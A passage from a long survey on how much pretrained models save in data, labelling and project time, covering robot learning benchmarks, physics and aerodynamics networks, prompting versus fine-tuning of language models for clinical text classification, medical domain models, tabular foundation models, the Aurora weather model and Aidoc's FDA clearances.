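*RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar saving in simulation. The researchers built 365 household tasks, such as loading a dishwasher, and thousands of virtual kitchens. They then pretrained GR00T N1.5, a robot model from the chip company Nvidia, on 300 of the tasks, with 100 human demonstrations of each. They added 1,615 hours of computer-generated demonstrations of 60 simple tasks.

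Next, they fine-tuned the model on 50 tasks in kitchens it had not trained in. Sixteen of those tasks were absent from the pretraining data. The table gives success rates in percent for 50, 150 and 500 demonstrations per task.

| Tasks | No kitchen pretraining: 50 | 150 | 500 | Kitchen pretraining: 50 | 150 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step, in pretraining | 38.7 | 50.6 | 60.6 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 68.5 |
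| Multi-step, in pretraining | 11.0 | 22.7 | 35.0 | 25.4 | 34.6 | 40.6 |
| Multi-step, new | 11.2 | 27.5 | 33.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 | 42.1 |
| Average | 21.0 | 34.3 | 43.7 | 35.9 | 42.2 | 51.1 |

On average, the pretrained model did about as well with 50 demonstrations as the other model did with 150, and about as well with 150 as the other did with 500. The threefold figure comes from these comparisons.

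The saving on the new tasks is smaller than the average. With 50 demonstrations, interpolation gives a saving of roughly six times on the single-step tasks, four times on the familiar multi-step tasks and two times on the new ones. These ratios are rough because each result for the new tasks comes from 480 attempts and could easily be off by four points.

The saving on new tasks also depended heavily on the pretraining data. When Nasiriany and colleagues left out the computer-generated demonstrations, success on the new tasks with 50 demonstrations rose from 22.7% to 32.3%. The model without kitchen pretraining needed 500 demonstrations to reach nearly the same rate, 33.3%, and interpolation suggests that pretraining cut the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of about eight. The generated demonstrations varied in quality and covered only simple tasks, so adding 1,615 hours of them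 lowered success. A wide range of tasks helped more. Success on the new tasks was only 23.8% when the human demonstrations covered 50 tasks instead of 300.

The model without kitchen pretraining probably started from Nvidia's public weights, which already encode a great deal of robot data, as the models in Nasiriany and colleagues' other experiments did. If so, the threefold saving comes from adding kitchen pretraining to an existing robot model. The experiment has no run from random weights, so it can't show the total saving from pretraining.

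Learning new tasks also made the model worse at old ones. In a separate test, the researchers trained a model on simple tasks and then on three rounds of longer ones. Its success rate on the simple tasks fell from 41.5% to 10.6%. A developer who keeps fine-tuning one model may have to save a copy for each task or keep the old demonstrations in the training data.

### Larger robot models

Newer models use far more pretraining data. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) pretrained a model on more than 100,000 hours of movements that people recorded with handheld grippers, which are cheaper to use than robots. It then trained the model on about 10,000 more hours, most of them from robots.

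The group fine-tuned this model on four tasks it had kept out of its own robot data: packing a phone, loading laundry, refilling a printer and packing a box. With 36 hours of demonstrations across all four, the model succeeded in 75% of attempts, compared with 40% for π0.5, a leading earlier model. But π0.5 and the other comparison model were also pretrained, and the group trained no policy from scratch on these tasks, so the comparison doesn't measure how many demonstrations pretraining saves. The group also ran only ten attempts per task with each model, so seven successes could mean a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

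Another experiment in the same paper does isolate the effect of pretraining on movement data. One version of the model started from weights trained only on images and text, while others first trained on up to 20,000 hours of gripper recordings. All versions then received the same robot training. Success rose from 26% without the recordings to 53% with an eighth of them and 75% with all of them. The rooms and objects in this test were new, but the tasks were in the robot training data, so this large gain is not evidence that pretraining helps with new tasks.

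The strongest result on new tasks comes from the RoboCasa365 benchmark. After training on the benchmark's standard demonstrations, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 32.1% of attempts at the 16 new tasks without any demonstrations of them. GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 4.4% in the equivalent test. This suggests that a strong enough pretrained model can sometimes do a new task by combining skills it already has, with no new data. But the two models differ in size, design and training data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from pretraining.

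### Particle jets

Physicists can test transfer more easily than roboticists because they have large amounts of simulated data. In *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026) used 100 million simulated jets, which are sprays of particles produced by collisions in an accelerator. They pretrained networks to sort jets into ten classes, generate new jets, or fill in missing particles, and also tried every combination of these tasks. They then fine-tuned the networks on two tasks with other datasets and compared them with networks trained from scratch.

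One task was to identify jets produced by top quarks. The networks trained from scratch had their own tuned learning rates, unlike the Toyota baseline. Pretraining on classification worked best with all 1.2 million labelled jets, but with only 10,000, it worked best to combine classification with filling in missing particles. Pretraining only on generation never beat training from scratch.

On the other task, generating realistic jets, the result was reversed. One measure compares how often real and generated jets split into two prongs, and a lower score means a closer match. The middle-sized network scored 2.0 when trained from scratch and 1.1 after pretraining on both classification and generation. Pretraining on classification alone gave 3.6, worse than no pretraining. All the networks had trained on the same kind of data, but pretraining improved generation only when it had included generating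 jets.

Elsharkawy and colleagues also fine-tuned saved copies from different stages of pretraining. For their largest network, performance on the top-quark task peaked well before pretraining finished, then levelled off or fell. The network was still improving at the pretraining task, but that no longer helped with the new one. They fine-tuned each copy only once, so the exact peak is uncertain. In a separate test with their smallest network and 10,000 labelled jets, increasing the pretraining data from 100,000 to 100 million jets made almost no difference on average.

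Developers can easily check for an early peak by saving copies of the model during pretraining and trying several on the new task. The Toyota team left the choice of copy to future work, so its savings might have been larger with an earlier copy.

### Aircraft wings

In aerodynamic design, each training example is a computer simulation of air flowing over a shape, which takes a lot of computation. *Towards a Foundation-Model Paradigm for Aerodynamic Prediction in Three-dimensional Design* (Yang, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to predict the pressure and friction on a wing's surface without running the full simulation.

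The pretraining set had 28,856 simulations of 4,239 simple, varied wings, each described by 37 numbers. The fine-tuning set had detailed variations on one NASA research wing, each described by 153 numbers, and some of these shapes fell outside the range of the pretraining set. With 450 simulations of the new wings, the pretrained network's average error was 0.36%. That is 84.2% lower than the error of a network trained from scratch, which works out at about 2.3%.

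Without a label-efficiency curve, this gain doesn't show how many simulations pretraining saves. The pretraining set was also 64 times as large as the fine-tuning set, so a company that had to create it would need many wing projects to recover the cost. Yang and colleagues have released their data and weights, so other designers can avoid that expense. They say the model is not meant for arbitrary shapes.

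### How new the new tasks were

In all these studies, the new task belonged to a system that pretraining had already covered. Toyota's robots used the same arms, and the new kitchen tasks used the same simulated robot and the same basic skills. The flow around the new wings followed the same equations, at speeds and angles within the pretraining range. The tasks were new combinations of familiar parts, or more detailed versions of them.

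Pretraining also helped most when it included the kind of output that the new task required. The jet networks could transfer generation only after training on it. Xiaomi's model did poorly when it started from images and text and had to learn movement from the robot data alone. Pretraining may therefore help a robot much less with an unfamiliar kind of movement than with familiar movements in a new order.

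The kitchen results hint at this. With pretraining and 500 demonstrations, the model succeeded in 87% of attempts to sort bottles for recycling but only 20% of attempts to tip vegetables from a pan onto a plate. Both tasks were new, but the tipping movement has little in common with the other tasks. The tipping task may simply be difficult, though. The model never succeeded at fetching toast, even though that task was in its pretraining data.

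A better test would remove a whole skill from pretraining. RoboCasa365 sorts its simple tasks by skill, so researchers could remove every demonstration that involves turning a knob. They would pretrain one copy of a network on what remains and another on an equally large set that includes knob turning. They would compare both with a small policy tuned for the task and a network that starts from random weights. All four would learn to turn knobs from 10, 20, 40 and more demonstrations, with several training runs at each size.

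If the copy without knobs needs as many demonstrations as the network with random weights, pretraining helps only with movements it has already covered. If that copy needs almost as few as the copy with knobs, the saving extends to new skills. Researchers could repeat the test for other skills, then for a different robot arm, and confirm the main results with blind trials in real kitchens. An equivalent test for the aerodynamic model would be to pretrain on wings and fine-tune on car bodies.

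## Whether a general model needs further training at all

The pretrained robots usually needed new demonstrations for each new task. But people can describe many tasks to a language model in words, and a general model can often follow the description with no change to its weights. Where that works, it saves more than any other kind of transfer, because the developer needs no training labels or training run and can use the same model for every task.

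### How a prompt takes the place of training

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word from the text before it. When a developer prompts it to sort hospital notes, its answer is the label y with the highest value of

P(y | instructions, examples, note; θ)

where θ stands for the weights, which stay fixed. Suppose the task is to find notes that report a fall, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for one note and "no" 0.2. If the developer adds "ignore falls before this admission", the same weights may now favour "no".

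Prompting works without further training because pretraining text contains many passages in which a description or a series of examples determines what comes next, so a model has to use them to predict well. Researchers call a prompt without solved examples "zero-shot" and a prompt with a few of them "few-shot".

### Sorting radiology reports

At Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan, words such as "fracture" and "tumor" in a radiology report can trigger an alert, so "no evidence of fracture" may set off a false alarm. In *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection*, Weng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of filtering out such phrases. One was to prompt GPT-5.3 Chat, a general model from OpenAI, with instructions and ten solved examples. The other was to fine-tune three small language models on up to 4,200 expert-labelled reports.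 GPT-5.3 Chat reached an F1 of 0.974 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and the best small model reached 0.985.

The prompt replaced the training set, but several jobs remained:

1. Writing the instructions. A radiologist revised them six times, using about 80 reports, which took an estimated 6 to 12 hours.
2. Building a test set. This one had 1,200 labelled reports. Labelling took 3 hours per 100 reports, so the test set represents about 36 hours of work.
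3. Checking errors. The model returned each report with the negated phrases removed, but it could also change other words, so the team wrote a program to align its output with the original.
4. Paying for each use. GPT-5.3 Chat cost $21.80 for the 1,200 test reports. ALBERT, one of the small models, cost one cent.

Labelling all 6,000 reports for training, validation and testing takes 180 hours, at 3 hours per 100. The prompted version needs about 44 to 50 hours, so it saves almost three-quarters of the expert's time. The estimate is rough because the team extrapolated the labelling time from a small sample and worked out the prompt-writing time afterwards from its logs. If an hour of the expert's time costs $50, the saving is worth about $6,600. GPT-5.3 Chat's fees would use that up after roughly 365,000 reports, and the hospital's archive holds millions.

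A developer can also have the large model label the training set and then fine-tune a small model on those labels, a method called distillation. GPT-5.3 Chat labelled the 4,200 training reports for about $76. With these labels instead of the expert's, ALBERT's score fell from 0.977 to 0.972, but BERT's fell from 0.985 to 0.949, and the share of terse negations such as "(–) metastasis" that BERT found fell from 97% to 66%. A distilled model therefore still needs a test set labelled by a person.

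Prompting can also require many labelled examples before the results can be trusted. In *Decoding Complications*, Asperger, Weller and colleagues (2026) prompted models to sort short notes from a German stroke registry into 89 categories. They labelled 1,000 notes to choose a model and improve the prompt, then another 300 to test it. Adding rules of interpretation and a list of abbreviations raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 88.9 to 92.4 out of 100 on the first 1,000 notes. It scored 96.5 on the 300 test notes, but the two clinicians saw its labels before agreeing on the final answers, which may have raised the score. The study did not test a fine-tuned model, so it shows that prompting can work well on such notes, but not that it works better than fine-tuning.

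### How many labels fine-tuning needs to overtake prompting

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) examined how many labelled examples a fine-tuned small model needs to become more accurate on average than a prompted large one. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on increasing numbers of examples and repeated each run 100 times. The table gives the number of labelled examples at which the best fine-tuned model became more accurate than the best prompted one.

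| Task | Classes | To overtake zero-shot | To overtake few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a spoken command | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| Type of question | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| Encyclopedia topic | 14 | 40 | 50 |
| News topic | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| Whether two sentences mean the same | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2 | 350 | 500 |
| Whether a film review is positive | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
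| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |

The paper's title gives 100 labels as the overall figure, but the range matters more to a developer because tasks with two classes needed far more labels than the rest. Fine-tuning on few labels also gives erratic results, so a developer who wants to be fairly sure that fine-tuning will beat prompting needs about two to three times as many labels on average.

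The prompted models in that study were GPT-4o-mini and open models with at most 13 billion weights, all weak by 2026 standards. Fine-tuning needs more labels to beat a stronger prompted model. In the radiology study, GPT-5.3 Chat was on average slightly, but not significantly, ahead of the small models fine-tuned on 42 to 840 labels, and slightly behind those fine-tuned on 1,260 to 4,200. Fine-tuning therefore overtook it somewhere in the hundreds or low thousands of labels. Fine-tuning overtook two weaker prompted models with far fewer labels.

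*Small or Large?* (Gondara, Sayle and colleagues, 2025) compares small models fine-tuned on pathology reports from a cancer registry in British Columbia with a zero-shot Mistral model with 12 billion weights. With 40,000 labels for deciding whether a tumour is reportable, the best public small model scored 0.97 and Mistral 0.76. With 16,000 labels for sorting tumours into 19 groups, the scores were 0.85 and 0.54. The third task, identifying the type of leukemia, had only 1,000 labels. GatorTron, a small model pretrained on clinical text, still beat Mistral by 0.78 to 0.65, but the general-purpose RoBERTa scored 0.61, so 1,000 labels were too few for it to beat even a fairly weak prompted model.

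A small set of labels can be used to train a simple classifier on frozen text features instead of fine-tuning the model. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) cites a case with 189 training examples in which such a classifier was more accurate than every zero-shot language model tested.

Prompting was much weaker on medical images in 2024. Woerner and Baumgartner (2024), in *Navigating Data Scarcity using Foundation Models*, tested models that match an image to a written description on 19 medical datasets. Their zero-shot AUROC averaged 0.32 to 0.40, worse than guessing, while a simple classifier given one labelled image per class reached 0.63 to 0.68. Those models are much older than current general models that accept images, so the result is weak evidence of how well prompting works on scans in 2026.

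### A test on 46 published tasks

The broadest recent comparison is *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* by Šuppa and Kopčan (2026). They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, on 46 English test sets from recent language research papers, in place of each paper's own model. Jev takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option.

With a prompt alone, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 46 test sets. Eight of those 12 methods had not been trained on the paper's labels, which made them a weaker comparison than a fully trained classifier. Jev matched or beat only four of the 38 methods that had been trained on them. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately included many hard tasks, so prompting would probably succeed more often on a random sample. They also tried OpenAI's equivalent model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, on 45 of the test sets,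 and the outcome was broadly the same on 41.

They then took 13 tasks on which Jev had fallen short and gave each approach 500 training labels, plus 376 to 1,000 more for validation. The table shows how much of the gap between the plain prompt and the published method each approach typically closed.

| Use of the 500 labels | Gap closed | Typical cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Search for better questions for Jev | 72% | $1.66 |
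| Fine-tune a small language model | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| Fine-tune Qwen3.8-27B with LoRA | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

The search does not change Jev's weights. A language model generates many versions of the question, Jev answers them, and a small logistic regression learns how to combine the answers. This did about as well as fine-tuning a small model, so a team without a graphics processor can still make good use of its labels. But a large general model with LoRA clearly did best. Many earlier studies compared a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, so they could not separate the effect of model size from the effect of training. Here, after only an hour of training, the large open model came close to methods that mostly had far more labels.

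### Rules that are not in the prompt

Šuppa and Kopčan attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to rules that the annotators had followed but the label names did not state. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "incitement to violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. They gave 150 test posts that label, while Jev applied its literal meaning and gave it to 85.

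Writing down unstated rules helps, but most of the gain in this test came from something else. Adding sentences that stated such rules raised the score by 2.5 points, compared with 14.4 for the full set of improved questions.

A model can learn an unwritten local rule through fine-tuning if the labels follow that rule. Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, tested this on billing codes at University Hospital Essen. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on about 450,000 radiology reports whose codes were already in the billing system, so no new labels were needed. On 500 real reports, the model had an F1 of 70.3, compared with 58.2 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, even though their prompts included the official code definitions and two examples. Without those additions, GPT-5 scored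 11.0.

The researchers then removed the hospital's own surcharge codes, which often had no basis in the report text, along with 150 reports that mostly depended on them. GPT-5's score rose to 89.5, while the fine-tuned model scored only 74.2. This test was probably unfair to the fine-tuned model, which had been trained to add the surcharges and now lost points for doing so. Still, GPT-5 evidently interpreted the reports well but lacked the hospital's rules.

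A model trained on one hospital's labels may not work as well at another. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, trained models on about 600 snippets of childbirth notes from New York to recognise stigmatising and flattering language about patients. The fine-tuned GatorTron scored 0.96, and the best prompted model, with 70 billion weights, scored 0.87. On notes from many specialties in Boston, the same two models scored 0.66 and 0.62. A word's meaning can depend on the ward. "Difficult" was neutral when describing a delivery and stigmatising when describing a patient. Prompting was also very sensitive to wording in this study. Putting the key word before each snippet raised a zero-shot Llama model's score from 0.34 to 0.78.

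A developer whose only labeled data comes from a different dataset may do better by prompting a general model than by fine-tuning a small one. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) reports that the leading zero-shot systems clearly beat a small model fine-tuned on a different dataset. On average over ten datasets, they also came close to models fine-tuned on the target dataset.

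Prompting also works less well when the list of possible labels is long. Jev did not match the published method on any of the five test sets with more than 300 labels. In one of them, the task is to rank 737 techniques for attacking computer systems, and Jev was given only their names and descriptions. A trained model can also learn from past examples of each technique.

### The cost of each use

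*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) estimates that classifying a million sentences from film reviews costs $5 to $8 with a small fine-tuned model and $192 to $600 with GPT-4o or Claude 4.5. Newer services have narrowed that gap. Jev typically cost $50 per million items, and the systems in the emotion study cost about $20 per million requests. The texts differ in length, so these prices are only roughly comparable.

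A long prompt can cancel the saving. In the radiology study, the average report had 117 words, but each request to GPT-5.3 Chat contained about 6,550 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them instructions and examples. At that length, processing a million reports would cost around $18,000. A fine-tuned model can work without the long prompt.

For a few thousand documents, these fees are small compared with the cost of an expert's time. In *Prompt, Plan, Extract* (2026), open models extracted details from lung pathology reports without any training labels. The best model scored an F1 of 0.893, up to 6.7 points below the best trained system, which may be good enough for a registry that can't afford to label a training set.

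### Medical and financial language models

A developer can adapt a model to a whole field, rather than train it for one task, and then prompt it. BloombergGPT, introduced in 2023, was an early attempt to build a language model for finance. It has 50 billion weights, and about half of its training text was financial. Bloomberg trained it from random weights, so there is no general version of the same model to compare it with, and we can't tell from its scores alone how much the financial text helped.

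Medical models allow a cleaner comparison because developers usually make them by continuing to pretrain a public general model. Early results favoured specialisation. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that fine-tuned clinical models with 345 million weights substantially outperformed much larger models that learned the task only from examples in the prompt.

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared ten medical language models with their base models. They chose the best prompt for each model, because a prompt that suits the medical version may handicap the general one. On questions about clinical notes, with three solved examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better in 26.7% of comparisons and significantly worse in 56.7%. An earlier version of the study,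 *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024), tested seven of the models on medical knowledge questions, and the medical versions won 12.1% of comparisons and lost 38.2%. After fine-tuning on the questions, the medical models had a small average advantage of 1.6% in medical knowledge but none on clinical notes.

Jeong and colleagues suggest that general models have already learned much of what the extra training teaches. Most of the medical models were trained on public research articles, which may also have been in the general models' pretraining data. Such articles also differ greatly from hurried hospital notes.

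Newer medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (2026) compares several with their base models on a large set of medical tests, using the average win rate against other models. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 0.502, compared with 0.461 for its base, Gemma 3. AntAngelMed scored 0.552, compared with 0.517 for its base. These gains appeared on most of the datasets, so Jeong and colleagues' result does not hold for every medical model.

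A better general model can easily erase a gain of that size. In the stroke registry study, MedGemma 27B had an F1 of 64.4 with the first prompt, while Qwen 3.5, a newer general model of the same size, reached 87.2. Developers therefore have to repeat field-specific training on each new generation of general models, or the medical version soon falls behind.

The evidence for adaptation is strongest when a small model is trained further on local text. Gondara and colleagues continued GatorTron's pretraining on a million of the registry's own pathology reports. On the leukemia task, which had 1,000 labels, the model's score rose from 0.78 to 0.89. On the two tasks with 16,000 or more labels, its scores didn't change.

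### Models that read a whole table

Tabular foundation models apply the idea of prompting to rows of numbers. One of them is TabPFN, which Gao and colleagues used on hospital records. Each of the artificial tables in its pretraining follows a different made-up rule, and the network has to predict missing answers from the rows whose answers it can see. It gradually learns a general method for finding such rules. To use it, a developer supplies a complete table of labelled examples and a new row x, and the frozen network calculates

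prediction = f(x | (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂), …, (xₙ, yₙ))

The labelled rows work like solved examples in a prompt. The developer skips the training run and the search for settings, but still needs the labels.

Boosted trees have long been the standard choice for tables, so they are the natural comparison for TabPFN. TabPFN's developers reported in *Nature* in 2025 that, on classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest competing methods tuned for four hours. This is a much harder test than a comparison with untuned trees, and the result makes TabPFN a sensible first choice for small tables. The test did not cover tables with millions of rows, where trees have far more data to learn from and TabPFN would have to process the whole table as input.

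Such models can even control a robot. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Surprisingly Effective In-Context Robot Learners*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026) turned each moment of a demonstration into a table row, with compressed camera features as the inputs and the next movements as the values to predict. TabICLv2, a tabular model with no training on robot data, succeeded in 62.7% of attempts at unfamiliar simulated tasks when given one demonstration and 81.3% when given five. GR00T N1.5, fine-tuned on the same single demonstration, succeeded in 40.7%. Boosted trees with the same inputs as TabICLv2 also did worse, but one demonstration makes a very small table, which favors a pretrained model.

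### What would settle the matter

A decisive test would use private documents that no model could have trained on, from at least two hospitals or companies. Experts would write their labelling rules before labelling anything. Four systems would then do the same tasks: the best current general model with those rules in its prompt, a large open model with LoRA, a small fine-tuned model, and a small model trained on the large model's labels. Each would get 0, 10, 20, 40 and so on up to several thousand labels. For the prompted model, the labels could serve as examples or help improve the instructions.

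The researchers would record every hour that experts spend on prompts, labels and corrections, including labels for the test set, and add the fees for 1,000, 100,000 and 10 million documents. If the prompted model stays ahead until the others have thousands of labels, most small projects can do without further training. If LoRA overtakes it after a hundred labels, prompting is mainly useful for getting started quickly.

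Studies of medical and financial adaptation need one more control. Researchers would continue training two copies of a current general model for the same number of steps, one on text from the field and the other on additional general text, and choose the best prompt for each copy. If the specialised copy then performed better, its advantage would be due to the field's text and not simply to more training.

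## Whether needing less data shortens the whole project

Pretrained weights mainly speed up labelling and training, so the time they save on a whole project depends on how much of it those stages would otherwise take.

### How a tenfold saving shortens a project by a third

Let T be the length of a project without pretrained weights, p the share of that time spent on labelling and training, and s the factor by which pretrained weights speed up those two stages. Reuse may also add checks, which take an extra time a. The new length is:

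T_new = T × (1 − p + p/s) + a

Without *a*, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole program.

If labelling and training take 40% of a 12-month project and become ten times faster, the project takes 12 × (0.6 + 0.04), or about 7.7 months. The table gives the project length in months for other cases. These figures are illustrative and leave out the time for added checks.

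| Share spent on labelling and training | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.8 |
| 40% | 9.6 | 7.7 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 7.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

In the middle row, going from ten times as fast to a hundred times as fast saves only about two more weeks. In the top row, one month of added checks would cancel nearly all of the saving.

The speed-up is often smaller than the reduction in training labels. On the chest scans that McConnell and colleagues studied, the number of training labels fell tenfold, but the total number of labels, including those for validation and testing, fell by only 45%. If labelling and training became faster by that amount, the 12-month project would take about 9.8 months.

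The formula assumes each stage starts when the last one ends. Real teams overlap stages, and the slower of two parallel jobs then determines when the project can move on. If radiologists spend three months labelling scans while the IT department spends five months preparing the connection to patient records, finishing the labels in a week does not shorten the project.

However, a few hours of expert work can take up a lot of calendar time. In the radiology study by Weng and colleagues, labelling everything would take about 180 expert hours, while the prompted version needed 44 to 50. A radiologist who can spare four hours a week would need 45 weeks to label everything and 11 to 13 weeks for the prompted version. Labelling may well be the slowest part of such a project.

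The formula can also be used to check dramatic claims. If pretraining cuts a two-year project to eight weeks, the work it leaves unchanged must have taken less than eight weeks, or under 8% of the original time. That is hard to believe for a medical device, but possible for a narrower job, such as producing a working model from data that is already prepared.

### Weather forecasts in weeks

In 2025, Bodnar and colleagues introduced Aurora, a weather model with 1.3 billion weights, in *Nature*. They pretrained it on more than a million hours of data about the Earth's atmosphere and oceans, then fine-tuned it to forecast air quality, ocean waves, the paths of tropical cyclones and high-resolution weather. The AI researcher Ana Lucic says in the University of Amsterdam's *Breakthrough AI model could transform how we prepare for natural disasters* (2025) that small engineering teams can now complete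 development cycles in weeks instead of years.

Lucic is talking about development, and the results in the announcement compare Aurora with existing forecasts. Aurora did better than traditional models in 74% of cases for air quality and on 86% of targets for ocean waves. A weather service that wanted to rely on Aurora would still have to connect it to live observations, and would probably run it alongside the old system for some time.

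The comparison also seems to be with physics-based forecasting, in which large teams spend decades refining equations that a supercomputer then solves. Moving from that to a fine-tuned network changes two things: machine learning replaces physics, and pretrained weights replace random ones. A team that trained a network from scratch on the same data might also have needed much less than years. *End-to-end data-driven weather prediction* describes Aardvark, a purpose-built forecasting system that trained in about 100 hours of graphics-processor time, or roughly a day on four processors. Aardvark does a different job from Aurora's fine-tuned versions, so the two aren't directly comparable, but its example suggests that training time was not what made weather models slow to build.

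Weather forecasting suits fast projects because later observations serve as labels, so nobody has to label data by hand, and no patient consent is needed. Max Welling, one of the researchers behind Aurora, says in the same announcement that the speed-up builds on decades of research and on the vast datasets that traditional forecasting made available. Anyone who fine-tunes Aurora for a new task must still provide data for it. For flood risk or crop yields, which Welling's team names as possible uses, collecting that data could take longer than the rest of the project.

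Other groups can at least skip the pretraining, and each project that does so spreads the work of pretraining Aurora over one more task. *FlowDA* (2026) describes a system that fine-tunes Aurora to estimate the current state of the atmosphere from scattered observations, a step that comes before any forecast. Fine-tuning one version meant training 37 million parameters, about 3% of Aurora's size.

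### Aidoc's claim and its clearances

Aidoc sells software that flags urgent findings in hospital scans so that doctors read those scans sooner. In an announcement about a new version of its rib-fracture product, the company says foundation models shrink "innovation timelines from years to weeks".

This is Aidoc's claim about its own product, and the announcement gives no start date, finish date or comparison project. The rib-fracture product was also an easy case, because an earlier version already existed. The company presumably already had labelled scans, a tested way of delivering alerts and hospitals using the product. Aidoc acknowledges that foundation models take vast resources and extensive datasets to develop, and the weeks it cites don't include its research on them, which was entering its third year at the time.

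Better evidence came in January 2026, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026) cleared an Aidoc product that checks body CT scans for 11 findings at once, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction, liver injury and pelvic fracture. The algorithm is one module fine-tuned from a foundation model. Aidoc may market it only for prioritizing scans, not diagnosing them, and doctors still read every scan in full.

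The clearance shows that a company can take a single fine-tuned module covering many findings through one review. The FDA received the application on 17 September 2025 and decided 112 days later. Separate applications for the 11 findings would have meant far more paperwork, although Aidoc could have filed them at the same time. Aidoc avoided that paperwork by combining the findings in one product, and a network trained from scratch could in principle combine them too.

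The clearance provides little information about how long development took. The FDA assessed whether the product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, an Aidoc product for tears in the aorta that also came from a foundation model. According to the public summary, Aidoc trained the algorithm on images that people had labelled for each finding, but the summary doesn't include the number of labels or the time spent on them.

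Judging by the known dates, the whole project took longer than a few weeks. Aidoc says it finished its main validation study before it filed for clearance. Imaging Technology News (2026) reports that on 7 August 2025 the regulator gave the product "breakthrough" status, which is meant to speed up important devices. Even counting only from then, clearance took five months.

Validation was still a large job. Aidoc tested the product for the 11 findings on 1,769 scans from six US sites, and three senior radiologists provided the correct answers, according to Innolitics' (2026) copy of the FDA data. The AUROC had to exceed 0.95 for each finding, and it was 0.989 for pelvic fractures.

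In early 2026, the FDA granted a second clearance that added four more findings, including collapsed lung and large aortic aneurysm. Aidoc tested each finding on 280 cases, again with three radiologists and six sites. Four separate sets would have required 1,120 scans, but the study used 772, or 31% fewer, so some scans must have served for more than one finding. Each finding still needed 280 test cases, however few labels the fine-tuning took.

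More findings can also mean more work after installation. AuntMinnie's *Aidoc secures new FDA clearance for CT triage system* reports that the software catches 97% of cases and leaves 98% of scans without the finding unflagged, according to the company's averages across the 11 findings. If its mistakes on different findings were independent, about one in five scans with none of the 11 conditions would trigger at least one alert (1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20). The real rate is probably lower because mistakes tend to fall on the same difficult scans, but a hospital would need to measure it before deciding how staff should respond.

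Aidoc also forecast in January 2026 that it would extend the product to all CT and X-ray work within 18 months, or by about July 2027. Even without internal records, outsiders could take a steady run of clearances by then as good evidence that each new finding takes the company much less time than before.

### Hours of training and months of preparation

Timings of single training runs are easy to find, and the runs are short. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* reports that fine-tuning open language models on clinical notes took between 1.3 and 12 hours on one graphics processor, and never more than about 3 hours on the hospital's own notes. In a year-long project, 12 hours is about 0.14% of the time, so faster fine-tuning would barely change the finish date.

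For retinal images, too, the difference in training time is too small to matter when planning a clinical project. Fine-tuning on 1,000 images takes little more than an hour, while Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on frozen features in only about 15 minutes.

Preparing the data usually takes longer, and reused weights don't remove that work. *How Much MRI Preprocessing Is Enough?* (Pang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work this takes for brain scans. Hospitals produce MRI scans with different orientations, resolutions and brightness scales, so developers standardise them before training. Pang and colleagues pretrained the same network on 20,000 scans at eight levels of preparation. At the two levels requiring the least work, training collapsed before completing one pass through the data. The least demanding level that worked put every scan into the same orientation and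 spacing and adjusted the brightness.

Heavier preparation, such as removing the skull from the image or warping each brain image to fit a template, took up to 37 times as much computing. Choosing the best level of preparation for each task, instead of the workable level that needed the least computing, raised overall performance by just 3.4 percentage points with one pretraining method and 1.8 with another. Only one of 24 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

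Detecting mild cognitive impairment, an early decline in memory or thinking, seemed to benefit most from more intensive scan preparation. With one of the pretraining methods, AUROC rose from 0.676 to 0.753 when all the scans got one of the most intensive kinds of preparation. It still reached 0.729 when the team prepared only the task's own 235 scans this way and kept the network pretrained on lightly prepared scans. Developers can therefore postpone the intensive preparation until they know that a task needs it. But a network pretrained on intensively prepared scans lost accuracy on lightly prepared ones, so anyone who downloads such a network has to reproduce its preparation steps, which a model trained on local data doesn't require.

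Old software can also cause delays. Engelmann and Bernabeu (2025) point out in *Training a high-performance retinal foundation model with half-the-data* that RETFound needs a version of Python that the language's maintainers no longer support. Hospitals often keep patient data in secure computing environments, where unsupported software may be difficult to install. Engelmann and Bernabeu also say that a model meant for patients needs the same care whatever weights it starts from. Developers must test it on images of realistic quality, make it reject unreadable ones and decide, for instance, whether software for diabetic eye disease should also report other diseases.

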